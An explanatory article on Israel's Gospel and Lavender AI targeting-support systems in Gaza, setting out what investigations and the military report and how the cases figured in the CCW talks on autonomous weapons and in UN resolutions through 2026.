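# Gospel and Lavender in the international debate on autonomous weapons

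## What are Gospel and Lavender, and are they autonomous weapons?

Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) and Lavender are software systems that analysts in the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) use to process intelligence on the Gaza Strip. Gospel suggests buildings and other objects as possible targets. Lavender stores and links data on people the military suspects of belonging to armed groups. Press investigations made both systems widely known during the war that followed the Hamas-led attack on southern Israel on 7 October 2023.

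States have been meeting in Geneva since 2014 to discuss autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, identify, select and attack targets without further human action. By every account, Gospel and Lavender only produce information or a recommendation, and a person approves the strike. Software of this kind is usually called an AI decision-support system. Whether it could also count as an autonomous weapon depends on facts that the Israeli military partly disputes, and on the wording of a definition that states have been drafting for years.

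### What the investigations report

*'A mass assassination factory'*, published by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call on 30 November 2023, bases its account of Gospel on conversations with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. One of them said the system processes more data than tens of thousands of officers could and recommends, in real time, sites to bomb. These include private homes where suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad live. A former officer said a person looks over each target before an attack but doesn't need to spend much time on it.

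Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told the Israeli news site Ynet earlier in 2023 that the military's AI-based targeting division had produced 100 new targets a day during the May 2021 operation, compared with the 50 a year that staff had at times produced before. In the first 35 days of the 2023 war, the military attacked 15,000 targets, about 430 a day, compared with roughly 136 a day in the 2021 operation. Gospel cannot account for the whole rise. The same sources say that commanders also relaxed the limits on expected civilian deaths and began to bomb the homes of junior members. Both changes enlarge the pool of targets, whatever software the analysts use.

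*‘Lavender’*, published by +972 Magazine on 3 April 2024, draws on accounts from six intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said developers trained Lavender on data about known members of the two armed groups, and that the software then searched for the same characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. According to the officers, it rated almost every resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine without naming Lavender. The book's examples of incriminating features include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

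Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. At its peak the list held 37,000 people, most of them supposedly junior. A senior officer whom the article calls B. said that the number changed constantly with the threshold, and that on days without enough targets his colleagues used a lower threshold to attack.

About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand. They found that Lavender had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases, and the army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. B. spent about 20 seconds on each junior suspect, enough to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

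The 10 per cent error rate comes from a single sample, and accuracy at one threshold does not hold at a lower one, which lets in weaker matches. The rate also depends on what the military meant by a Hamas operative. A source who worked with the data scientists said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people, but that is a rough figure, and the number wrongly marked may well be higher.

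To locate the people Lavender marked, officers used separate tracking software, including a system called "Where's Daddy?", which sent an alert when a marked person entered his family home. A targeting officer then marked the house for bombing. Sources said that in the early weeks the army allowed its forces to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians along with each junior suspect. One officer said that the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save munitions.

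### What the military confirms and denies

The IDF (2024) gave its fullest account of the two systems in a statement of 18 June 2024, last updated on 19 October 2026, which confirms that analysts use both. The IDF says Gospel combines separate datasets and suggests objects for an analyst to examine more closely. The military first used Gospel in an operation in 2021. The IDF calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" that organises and cross-references existing intelligence. It denies that either system selects targets autonomously and says its procedures forbid analysts to rely on either one alone. Under those procedures, an analyst must examine the sources and identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Each strike also requires its own assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm.

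The military had gone further in an April 2024 reply, published in full in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), where it denied using any AI that identifies militants or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This contradicts the reported ratings. Further evidence against the denial comes from a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of the data science and AI centre in the military's Unit 8200, footage of which +972 Magazine obtained. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, ranks the results and applies a threshold, though he stressed that people make the final decisions. The June statement does not repeat the denial about prediction or mention a rating.

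The military's description of Gospel has also changed. In a statement on 2 November 2023, quoted by +972 Magazine, its spokesperson said that the system "enables the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) likewise reported that the military said it used AI to select many targets in real time. By June 2024 the official position was that these tools cannot "generate targets on their own". The descriptions are compatible if an analyst confirms everything the software produces, but the earlier one is much closer to the unnamed officers' accounts.

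Both sides therefore agree that the two systems exist, that they are used in targeting work and that a human gives approval. The ratings, the list of 37,000, the 20 seconds and the 10 per cent all come from unnamed officers. Much of the military's answer concerns what its procedures require, whereas the officers describe what they did during a few weeks of 2023. These could both be true if the officers did not follow the written procedures. But the accounts conflict over whether the army authorised the shortcut, as the officers say it did.

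Human Rights Watch reported in *Gaza* that it had not been possible to document when and where the military uses these tools, or how far it combines them with other intelligence. The public record therefore does not show how many of the 37,000 the military attacked, or which strikes began with a suggestion from Gospel. The missing information also makes it hard to check the military's claim, reported by The Jerusalem Post, that the tools have "minimized collateral damage".

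### Where the systems sit in the targeting process

Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems enter the long process leading to a strike at different points. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), condenses published military doctrines into four phases. The last column below compares reported Israeli practice with these phases.

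| Phase | What happens | Role of autonomous weapons | Reported practice in Gaza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals | Commanders set the aims of the targeting effort | None | The army makes every member of Hamas's military wing a target, whatever his rank |
| 2. Target development | Staff identify targets, draw up lists and choose the means of attack | None | Gospel suggests buildings; Lavender rates people; officers choose the munition |
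| 3. Execution | Forces find the target and attack it | They identify, select and engage the target | "Where's Daddy?" alerts an officer; aircraft bomb the house |
| 4. Assessment | Staff judge the effect of the attack | None | No reported role for Gospel or Lavender |

The phases often overlap or run backwards in practice, but the division shows why Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from decision-support systems. The weapons are used only in execution, while decision support can be used in any phase. Their example for phase 2 is software that flags a person whose pattern of life correlates with that of other suspects, which closely resembles Lavender as reported. They place "Where's Daddy?" in phase 3 because it reports the location of someone already on a list.

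An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person acts on the output. Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, Israeli academics whose view appears in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), therefore call the use of tools like Gospel and Lavender only a "very preliminary" part of targeting. This is correct about the order of steps but weaker as reassurance, because a commander in phase 3 chooses among the names and buildings supplied in phase 2.

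### The Geneva definition

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty, in force since 1983, under which states prohibit or restrict weapons they consider excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its parties decide by consensus in Geneva, so one objection can block a decision. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2016, in which states discuss autonomous weapons. In 2023, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the parties instructed the group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", without settling whether the instrument would be a treaty. Since 2024, the Dutch chair has collected these elements in an evolving draft called the rolling text.

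The draft builds on international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), especially three of its duties. Distinction requires an attacker to target only fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precautions in attack are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify the target and spare civilians. These duties bind states and people whatever technology they use, so they apply to a strike that began with Gospel or Lavender even if neither system is an autonomous weapon.

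The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of at least one weapon with technological components. The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". A system still fits the description if an operator has set the parameters of the target, or if it is used only to damage objects or to injure. States could still change the description or exclude certain types of system, and the whole text was provisional until they reached consensus on all of it.

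The automatic transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows delegates debating a revised draft on 1 September 2026. The chair proposed replacing "functionally integrated" components with components that "operate together", and he added the words "with lethal force". The draft also excluded any system for which the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack determine the specific target or a specific group of targets. States still disagreed over whether those people must also determine the timing or circumstances of the engagement. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair later told a preparatory committee that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed. None of the variants debated that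 week changes the result for Gospel and Lavender.

### Applying it to Gospel and Lavender

Both systems are intelligence software, and neither contains a weapon. Other people fly the aircraft that carry the bombs. The definition allows the weapon and the software to be separate parts if they form one working combination, and a lawyer might read "operate together" as covering the whole chain from Lavender through "Where's Daddy?" to the aircraft. But according to the reporting, people transfer the output from each step to the next. A source told +972 Magazine that users copied names from the target lists and pasted them into the tracking software, and an officer marked the house after an alert.

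The military says analysts identify and select targets, with the software as an aid. The officers say that during the early weeks Lavender did most of the identifying and, once someone had set a threshold, most of the selecting as well. The definition requires a system to identify, select and engage targets. Neither the officers nor the military describe Gospel or Lavender as releasing a weapon, so neither system meets the definition on either account.

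The usual answer, which Blanchard and Bruun share, is that the Israeli tools are decision-support systems and fall outside the definition. Even in the harshest account, humans intervene: an officer confirms that the target is a man, the army applies its limit on civilian deaths, and a crew carries out the attack. The definition sets no minimum standard for this intervention, so a 20-second check counts as much as a full day's review, though whether it should is a separate question. The exclusion in the September draft supports the same answer, because an officer who approves a strike on one man in one house has, at least formally, determined a specific target.

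Gospel and Lavender would count as autonomous weapons only if someone connected their output to a weapon that could act on it and commanders gave up approval of each engagement. If a pilot bombs every house on a list that nobody has checked, a human is still engaging the targets. Humans can also keep control when a system is connected directly to a weapon. In the manual mode of the American Patriot missile system, the operator decides whether to engage the target that the system has detected and selected; in "auto-fire" mode, the system engages it independently. Because the same equipment can operate in either mode, Blanchard and Bruun look more to a system's configuration, its rules of engagement and its connection to a weapon than to the type of software.

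If the military fed Lavender's ratings and the "Where's Daddy?" alerts into armed drones that attacked anyone rated above a threshold as soon as his phone reached his home, an officer would still have chosen the threshold. But under the December text, a system can be an autonomous weapon even if an operator sets its parameters. Approving the names in advance might not change that either. In the United Nations transcript, Norway's delegate read the draft exclusion as covering one individual target, or one group together in space and time, such as a convoy of tanks on a road. Named fighters scattered across the battlefield would not qualify. On that reading, drones working through a list of thousands would be autonomous weapons even if an analyst had spent a day reviewing each name.

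## What did the case change in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons?

The reports from Gaza gave supporters of a treaty a current example to argue from, but had much less effect on the text under negotiation. In September 2026, states adopted a description of autonomous weapons that still leaves out software that only recommends targets. Some clauses in the drafts address problems raised by Gospel and Lavender, but delegates were discussing those problems before the Lavender report came out.

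### Who raised Gaza, and how

Gaza came up in the GGE in March 2024, four weeks before +972 Magazine published its article on Lavender. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a research and training institute, asked states to pay more attention to real conflicts. GCSP (2024) did not name Israel or Gospel, but it pointed to Ukraine and Gaza, where it said algorithms already assisted targeting decisions under varying degrees of human oversight. It warned of "nominal human control", in which a person formally supervises a system but cannot seriously question its suggestions. People tend to defer more to a machine as it becomes more autonomous, so a vague requirement of human control could make a weapon look lawful without providing a working safeguard. The institute also said there was clear evidence that AI-enabled targeting does not reduce civilian casualties, though it gave no figures.

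In a working paper for the November 2024 annual meeting of CCW parties, the State of Palestine (2024) called Gaza an "extremely urgent real-life case" of the use of AI and autonomous weapons. It described the widespread use of Gospel (which it spelled "Hasbora") and Lavender as the primary reason for the large number of civilian deaths. It complained that many governments, including some that claim to champion regulation, were "more comfortable speaking in theoretical terms" than discussing what Israel was doing. It added that Israel had begun to export such systems, which made them a concern for every state.

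Palestine asked for a binding instrument that would, in particular, prohibit autonomous weapons designed to target humans. It wanted a moratorium on developing such weapons until states had agreed on safeguards. It also demanded an arms embargo on Israel and curbs on the sale of surveillance technology.

These demands do not fit the case very well. Besides the two targeting systems, the Palestinian paper covers remote-controlled quadcopters and the facial recognition systems Red Wolf and Blue Wolf, which Israel uses in the West Bank. A ban on autonomous weapons would cover almost nothing Palestine described, because the quadcopters have human operators and the facial recognition systems have no weapons. Covering them would require a much wider definition, which Palestine did not propose. Palestine's claim about the cause of the deaths also goes beyond the evidence, since commanders had relaxed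 the limits on civilian casualties at the same time.

The complaint about other governments has more support. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, summarised the November meeting for Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons. The Arab Group, the Non-Aligned Movement, Pakistan, Venezuela and others condemned or expressed concern about Israel's attacks in Gaza and Lebanon. The European Union, Germany, Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and the United States supported Israel's right to defend itself but voiced concern about the humanitarian situation. But in Varella's summary of the debate on autonomous weapons, which does not cover every statement, only Palestine mentions Gospel and Lavender. Israel's other critics spoke about bombs in populated areas and white phosphorus. Ireland and Norway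 listed Gaza with Ukraine, Lebanon and Sudan, and Varella does not report either of them naming Israel.

Non-governmental organisations had a further reason to be careful. Russia had refused to confirm the rules of procedure for that meeting unless they spoke only once, after the states had finished, and in a "nonpoliticized manner". Several delegations rejected this, and the meeting went ahead informally. When the GGE opened its last session on 31 August 2026, Russia said its agreement to the rules would lapse if these organisations made "any accusations against state parties", according to a United Nations transcript. An organisation that accused Israel by name could have put everyone else's access at risk, a reason for caution that governments did not have.

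### Israel's position

Israel answered Palestine at the November 2024 meeting. According to Varella, the Israeli delegation said that Israel uses no AI system to choose targets autonomously, "let alone engage them", and that humans identify targets. The IDF had said much the same in June. Israel addressed who chooses targets, but did not discuss how much work a person must do before approving a recommendation.

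Israel's legal argument in the GGE predated this exchange and was broader. Acheson (2024), in *Red Flags of Automating Violence*, quotes Israel's delegation at the March session as seeing "no basis in IHL" (international humanitarian law) for treating a lawful military objective differently because an autonomous weapon attacks it. Israel also argued that nobody can define a level of human interaction below which a weapon is inherently unlawful. Acheson, another opponent at Reaching Critical Will, concludes that Israel believes it may break the laws of war and use weapons without any human control. That does not follow from the words Acheson reports, because a government can hold that legality depends on how forces use a weapon in a particular setting and still accept that many uses are illegal. The American delegation took a similar view, arguing that the problem was misuse.

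Switzerland objected that the GGE had met for ten years because these machines would decide who lives and dies, which only humans had done before. But Israel's argument is harder to answer for decision-support systems. If the law sets no minimum of human involvement for a weapon that attacks by itself, it is difficult to see how it could set one for software whose output a person has to approve.

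On 1 September 2026, delegates debated paragraph 25 of the draft report, which describes an autonomous weapon. The chair had proposed to exclude from this description any system for which people determine both the specific target and the moment of engagement. According to the United Nations transcript, Israel wanted to delete the reference to the moment. Its delegate said that "the essential question here should be who determines the target", because a human has already made "the critical targeting judgment" by the moment of engagement.

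Adding a condition to an exclusion lets fewer systems qualify for it, which widens the description of an autonomous weapon. China opposed the addition for this reason. Its delegate said that since the First World War armies have had weapons that a target sets off passively, and that an operator cannot know in advance when that will happen. The United Kingdom, supported by Norway, Canada, Denmark and South Africa, wanted people to determine the "circumstances" of the engagement. The United States preferred the "timing of attack". Singapore replied that nobody can determine circumstances such as the weather or an enemy's movements, and suggested requiring people only to take the anticipated circumstances into account.

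The choice matters much less for Lavender than for a missile or drone that searches for its target after launch, because an officer who orders an air strike on one man's house tonight has already settled the target, the timing and most of the circumstances.

### Did anyone try to bring in decision-support systems?

According to SIPRI, some participants argued that the GGE's mandate covers software that informs targeting decisions, as in Gaza. The mandate refers to emerging technologies "in the area of" lethal autonomous weapon systems, and they argued that such software falls within that area because it raises similar legal and humanitarian concerns. SIPRI does not name these participants, and adds that the rolling text would not cover such software.

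The public debate in 2026 shows little sign of the idea. None of the first eleven delegations to speak on paragraph 25 on 1 September mentioned Gaza or decision support, though states also bargained in closed consultations, where somebody may have raised the matter. South Africa came closest to raising it openly when it welcomed the change from "functionally integrated" to "operate together" because the new wording took account of functions carried out as part of "a broader set of systems and capabilities". Israel welcomed the same change because it eased concerns that the old wording was too broad. The two delegations seem to have read the new phrase in opposite ways.

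The adopted version did not settle the matter. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari traces the wording from an "integrated combination" in November 2024 to weapons and components "operating together" in the final report. The chair maintained that the two phrases meant the same thing, but Sari doubts this. On his reading, the old phrase covered only functionally integrated components, meaning those a weapon needs in order to work. It excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without the data. Components that operate together can form a much looser network, in which one sensor finds a target, an analytical program processes the data and whichever weapon is available attacks.

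Sari also points to the word "capable" in the final text, which describes a combination capable of killing without an operator's intervention. On a literal reading, software might count as part of an autonomous weapon simply because it could feed information to one, and states might then have to review its legality as they would a new weapon's. This reading is the text's strongest basis for covering a system like Lavender, but it still requires the network to include a weapon that can attack on its own, and the reported chain from Lavender to the aircraft has none. Sari does not think states clearly intended this wider reading.

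Others wanted to keep the existing line between autonomous weapons and decision-support tools. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* draws that line at the ability to select a target without human intervention. The article calls it striking that states paid so little attention to what selection means while they spent two years arguing about whether to include the word "identify". The group dropped that word in May 2025, but it was back in the December draft. In a separate working paper, Sari (2026) proposes looking at how the operator and the system divide the work instead of arguing over these words. He breaks the duty to verify a target into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the target's legal status and making sure the attack is on that particular person or object. By the officers' account of the early weeks, the software did most of the first two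 tasks and much of the third.

### The clauses on human control and bias

Several provisions in the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 might have been written with Lavender in mind. The table compares them with the practices that officers described to +972 Magazine.

| Subject | What states should do when they use autonomous weapons | Reported practice with Lavender |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | Have a person assess the legal obligations, especially the effects of identifying and selecting targets | Officers spent about 20 seconds on a junior suspect |
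| Data bias | Prevent and reduce unintended bias, including in data sets | The training data included civil defence workers |
| Automation bias | Prevent and reduce it "as much as possible" | Officers adopted lists without examining the intelligence behind them |
| Scale | Limit target types, duration, area and number of engagements | The list reached 37,000 names |

All these provisions apply only to lethal autonomous weapon systems, so they would not have applied to Lavender even if they had been binding in 2023. They also use the word "should", which is weaker than the language of the draft's bans, such as the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye told the final session that the references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law.

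Most of these ideas are older than the reports on Gospel and Lavender. One delegate told the September 2026 session that states had created the GGE ten years earlier because of concern for human control, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia and the United States were resisting the term "human control" well before the war in Gaza, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, an undated report whose contents point to 2019. The United States resisted the term again in March 2026. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that the American delegation suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead, and that many delegations objected that this was too weak. Varella connects the American position with the use of AI for targeting in Iran and with Washington's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits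 on military use. Those events may have hardened a position that the United States already held.

The dates are closer together for bias, but the Lavender report did not put it on the agenda. Acheson reports that delegates were already debating bias in March 2024, before the Lavender article appeared, and GCSP raised automation bias in the same week. Canada, Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland, Mexico and Panama also submitted a paper on bias in autonomous weapons in 2024, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The Gospel article, published in November 2023, may have helped put bias on the agenda, but delegates in March were working from government submissions that drew on a decade of discussion, and nothing in these accounts links the clauses to Gaza.

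Autonomous weapons did come to be seen as a present concern. The GGE's chair, in a briefing that appears as the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, said that the group had begun with "a concern of the future" and now faced "a topic of today". However, he was talking about weapons that need little or no human intervention, and the war in Ukraine probably contributed as much to this change as the war in Gaza.

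### The Review Conference of November 2026

In September 2025, according to Automated Decision Research, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to negotiate from, and by the end of the March 2026 session the number of countries had passed 70. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, called paragraph 25 of the July draft "workable and principled" and warned states not to narrow it. But supporting the treaty did not mean supporting wider coverage, since most of its backers were defending a description that already left out decision-support systems.

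The parties had to decide on the next step at their Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol, a binding addition to the CCW, within a year. Elmer Schialer, Peru's ambassador, proposed a slower plan of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol at the end (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). He made the proposal as incoming chair of the committee responsible, so it was more an attempt at compromise than a Peruvian demand.

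France, Germany, Italy and Ireland were among 50 states that called on 22 October for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The United Kingdom did not join them. Israel, Russia and the United States opposed a timetable for binding rules. The United States largely preferred to let each state impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law, and Russia had argued in 2024 that existing law needed no adaptation.

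Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). If all of them are parties to the CCW, they make up about three quarters of its 128 parties, but this was not enough because the CCW decides by consensus.

According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the plan for a protocol had majority support early in the week, but by Thursday evening its main parts were all in square brackets, which mark disagreement. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and later "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning the draft still contained the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and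 by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold followed the talks closely and works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but news agencies confirm the main outcome.

States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but did not decide whether it will be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), while granting that it could also be seen as falling short. The new mandate goes slightly further than the earlier ones. In 2021, according to GGE on LAWS (2022), the parties told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", and in 2023 they asked for elements of an instrument. Because the instrument requires consensus, any state can still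 block it or keep it voluntary.

The wording of the new mandate reported by Løvold and the news agencies does not mention decision-support systems. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that the coming work should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which states can regulate (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). The expected task therefore leaves out software that is not part of a weapon. The same day, the director of Stop Killer Robots, Nicole van Rooijen, took a wider view and spoke of "autonomous weapons technology, including AI in the targeting cycle".

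A state could still propose a chapter on targeting software, since the contents of the instrument remain open and the definition is likely to be discussed again. The proposal would need the consent of Israel, Russia and the United States. Israel says humans already choose its targets, and Russia and the United States have not accepted binding rules even for weapons that attack on their own.

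## How did other UN bodies and the REAIM summits take up AI targeting?

The UN Human Rights Council and the General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote, without the consensus rule that weakened the Geneva mandate. Either body can therefore act over the objections of Israel, Russia or the United States, although its resolutions do not bind them. In a 2024 resolution about the Palestinian territories, the Council condemned the use of AI to aid military decisions. The Assembly has addressed the same kind of software in general terms and has so far asked only for reports and meetings. The REAIM summits, which a group of governments runs outside the UN, have produced voluntary recommendations.

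### The Human Rights Council's clause

The Council adopted resolution 55/28 on 5 April 2024, two days after +972 Magazine published its article on Lavender. Pakistan presented the text on behalf of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, according to the UN News report *Gaza*. The article on Gospel had already been out for four months, so the drafters may not have had Lavender in mind.

The UN Human Rights Council's resolution *Human rights situation in the Occupied Palestinian Territory, including East Jerusalem* (2024) mostly concerns the occupation, the blockade of Gaza, arms sales and accountability. It mentions AI only in half of one sentence, in paragraph 28. There the Council condemns Israel's use of explosive weapons with wide-area effects in populated parts of Gaza, and then "the use of artificial intelligence to aid military decision-making", with the qualification that this "may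 contribute to the commission of international crimes".

The words "by Israel" appear in the first half of the sentence, and the second half names no country, place or system. Because the whole resolution is about Israel's conduct, the second half is hard to read as referring to anyone else. Still, a government could vote for the resolution without formally accepting that Israel uses AI in this way.

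The phrase "to aid military decision-making" describes Gospel and Lavender better than anything in the CCW drafts. It matches even the IDF's account, in which analysts use the software as an aid. The dispute would be over the second part, whether that use may contribute to crimes.

The clause makes no request, but elsewhere in the resolution the Council called on states to stop selling arms to Israel, and to withhold surveillance technology if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that it might be used for abuses. It also asked its commission of inquiry to report on transfers of arms and dual-use goods. Targeting software might come under either heading, but the Council did not mention AI in those paragraphs.

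The vote was 28 to 6, with 13 abstentions. Argentina, Bulgaria, Germany, Malawi, Paraguay and the United States voted against, and France, India, Japan and the Netherlands were among those that abstained. Israel, which was not a member of the Council, had no vote. The result is weak evidence of governments' views on AI, because they were voting on the whole resolution. Germany objected that the text did not mention Hamas and prejudged accusations such as apartheid. Israel's ambassador, Meirav Eilon Shahar, called the text further evidence of bias. UN News does not report that either objected to the clause on AI.

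### The General Assembly on autonomous weapons

Austria has sponsored a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, and the Netherlands and South Korea have sponsored a second series on AI in the military domain as a whole. States vote on each resolution in the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and then in the full Assembly.

| Resolution | Subject | Israel's vote | What the Assembly asked for |
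|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (December 2023) | Autonomous weapons | Abstained (in committee) | The views of states, collected by the Secretary-General |
| 79/62 (December 2024) | Autonomous weapons | Abstained | Two days of consultations in New York |
| 79/239 (December 2024) | Military AI other than autonomous weapons | In favour | A report on the views of states |
| 80/57 (December 2025) | Autonomous weapons | Against | Progress on the Geneva draft |
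| 80/58 (December 2025) | Military AI | Against | Three days of informal exchanges in Geneva |

All five are about technology in general, not a particular war, and none obliges a military to change how it chooses targets.

Resolution 78/241 was the UN's first on autonomous weapons, as Stop Killer Robots pointed out at the time. In committee, Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against it, according to Computer Weekly, and Israel was one of eight states that abstained. The United States neither opposed it nor abstained. Support in the full Assembly grew from 152 states in 2023 to 166 in 2024, according to the forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. Three states voted against the 2024 resolution, 79/62, and 15 abstained, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024).

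The 2024 resolution opens broadly. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) quotes a passage on the challenges raised by "new and emerging technological applications in the military domain", a phrase that could cover a system like Gospel. But the consultations that the Assembly ordered were about autonomous weapons.

Delegations from 96 states attended UN talks on autonomous weapons in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, describe this as the first mandated UN meeting on the subject at UN headquarters. Many delegations welcomed the chance to discuss matters that the CCW leaves aside, such as police use of autonomous weapons and their spread to armed groups. In their account, the talks covered more settings and users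 than those in Geneva, but still dealt with weapons that attack without human intervention. Most states also said they wanted the CCW to remain the main forum for now.

In December 2025, Israel and the United States both voted against resolution 80/57, which passed by 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions. The United States had voted for the 2024 text, and Israel had abstained. Bruun and colleagues suggest that the change of administration in Washington, rising geopolitical tension and objections to particular wording all contributed to these shifts. The 2025 text was modest. The Assembly called on the CCW parties to work towards completing their draft "with a view to future negotiations" but ordered no new meetings.

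In October 2026, a month before the CCW conference, the First Committee voted on the next resolution in the series. Stop Killer Robots counted 163 states in favour in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, seven more than it had counted at the same stage in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

### The General Assembly on military AI

The second track covers software that the first leaves out. In resolution 79/239, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to gather views on military AI, "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". As the IDF and most lawyers describe them, Gospel and Lavender fall within those other areas.

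UN Secretary-General António Guterres published the results in June 2025 as *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (A/80/78). It reproduces replies from 31 member states. A similar request about autonomous weapons had drawn 73 replies a year earlier, and Bruun and colleagues infer from this that governments have more developed positions on those weapons. The United States did not reply by the April 2025 deadline. Neither did the State of Palestine, although the request also went to observer states.

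The report summarises the replies mostly without saying which government held which view. Several states thought AI could make operations more precise and reduce the risk to civilians. The concerns it lists include less time for decisions, excessive trust in software, biased data and errors in selecting targets. According to Bruun and colleagues, many contributors considered the risks especially serious when AI supports decisions to use force.

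All of these concerns appear in the officers' accounts of Lavender, but the report attributes automation bias to "insufficiently trained human operators", which fits those accounts badly. According to the officers, the army had approved a 20-second check, which better training alone would not have lengthened.

Guterres went further than the summary in his own conclusions, recommending that states take steps towards "a dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. He did not propose a rule on targeting software.

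#### Israel's submission

In its reply, Israel said it had voted for resolution 79/239 and wanted a "professional and non-politicized" discussion. It argued that AI may help militaries comply with humanitarian law, and that such technologies "should not be negatively stigmatized". The submission does not mention Gaza, Gospel, Lavender or decision-support systems.

Some of the measures Israel endorses would still apply to such systems. It wrote that senior officials should oversee AI with "high-consequence applications", which it said include more than weapons. Recommending whom to bomb is surely one of them. Israel also supported legal reviews of military AI capabilities, accountability within a "responsible chain of human command and control", and "appropriate care" by the people who use these capabilities. It therefore accepts, at least on paper, that oversight duties extend beyond autonomous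 weapons, a wider view than it took in the CCW debate on definitions.

But the submission sets no standard for judging the reported practice. It does not say what appropriate care requires, how long an analyst should spend on a recommendation, or what error rate is too high. Israel's principles cover the software but place no definite restrictions on it. The State of Palestine's CCW paper of November 2024 asks for definite restrictions, but they mostly do not cover the software.

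#### From a report to a meeting

The next resolution, 80/58, acted on the Secretary-General's recommendation by setting up a three-day meeting. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Israel, Russia, the United States, Burundi and North Korea voted against. The United States had argued that deciding the future of AI at the UN would be a gross violation of national sovereignty, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026). Israel's vote is harder to explain, because it had written in a submission earlier that year that it "sees value in inclusive multilateral discussions" on this subject.

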